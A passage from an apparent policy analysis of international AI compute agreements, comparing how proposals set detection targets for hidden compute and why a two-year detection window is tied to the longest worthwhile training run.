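The leading proposals do not set a target for detection probability either. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them, including the MIRI draft, and finds that four specify numerical limits. These limits define how much compute counts as a violation, as the IAEA's significant quantities do for nuclear material, but not how likely inspectors must be to find one. The AI Futures Project estimates a different quantity, the amount of compute a country could hide.

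Parshall's 95% chance of detection within two years is the nearest thing to a target, but it is one researcher's working assumption, and Parshall calls the choice of a detection goal "largely a political decision". The two-year deadline has a firmer basis, because a training run is not worth continuing if a run started later, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake it. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile run at about 740 days under an agreement like MIRI's, which would slow progress in both chips and algorithms. At the current pace of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, so an agreement that limited training runs without slowing research would leave inspectors far less time.
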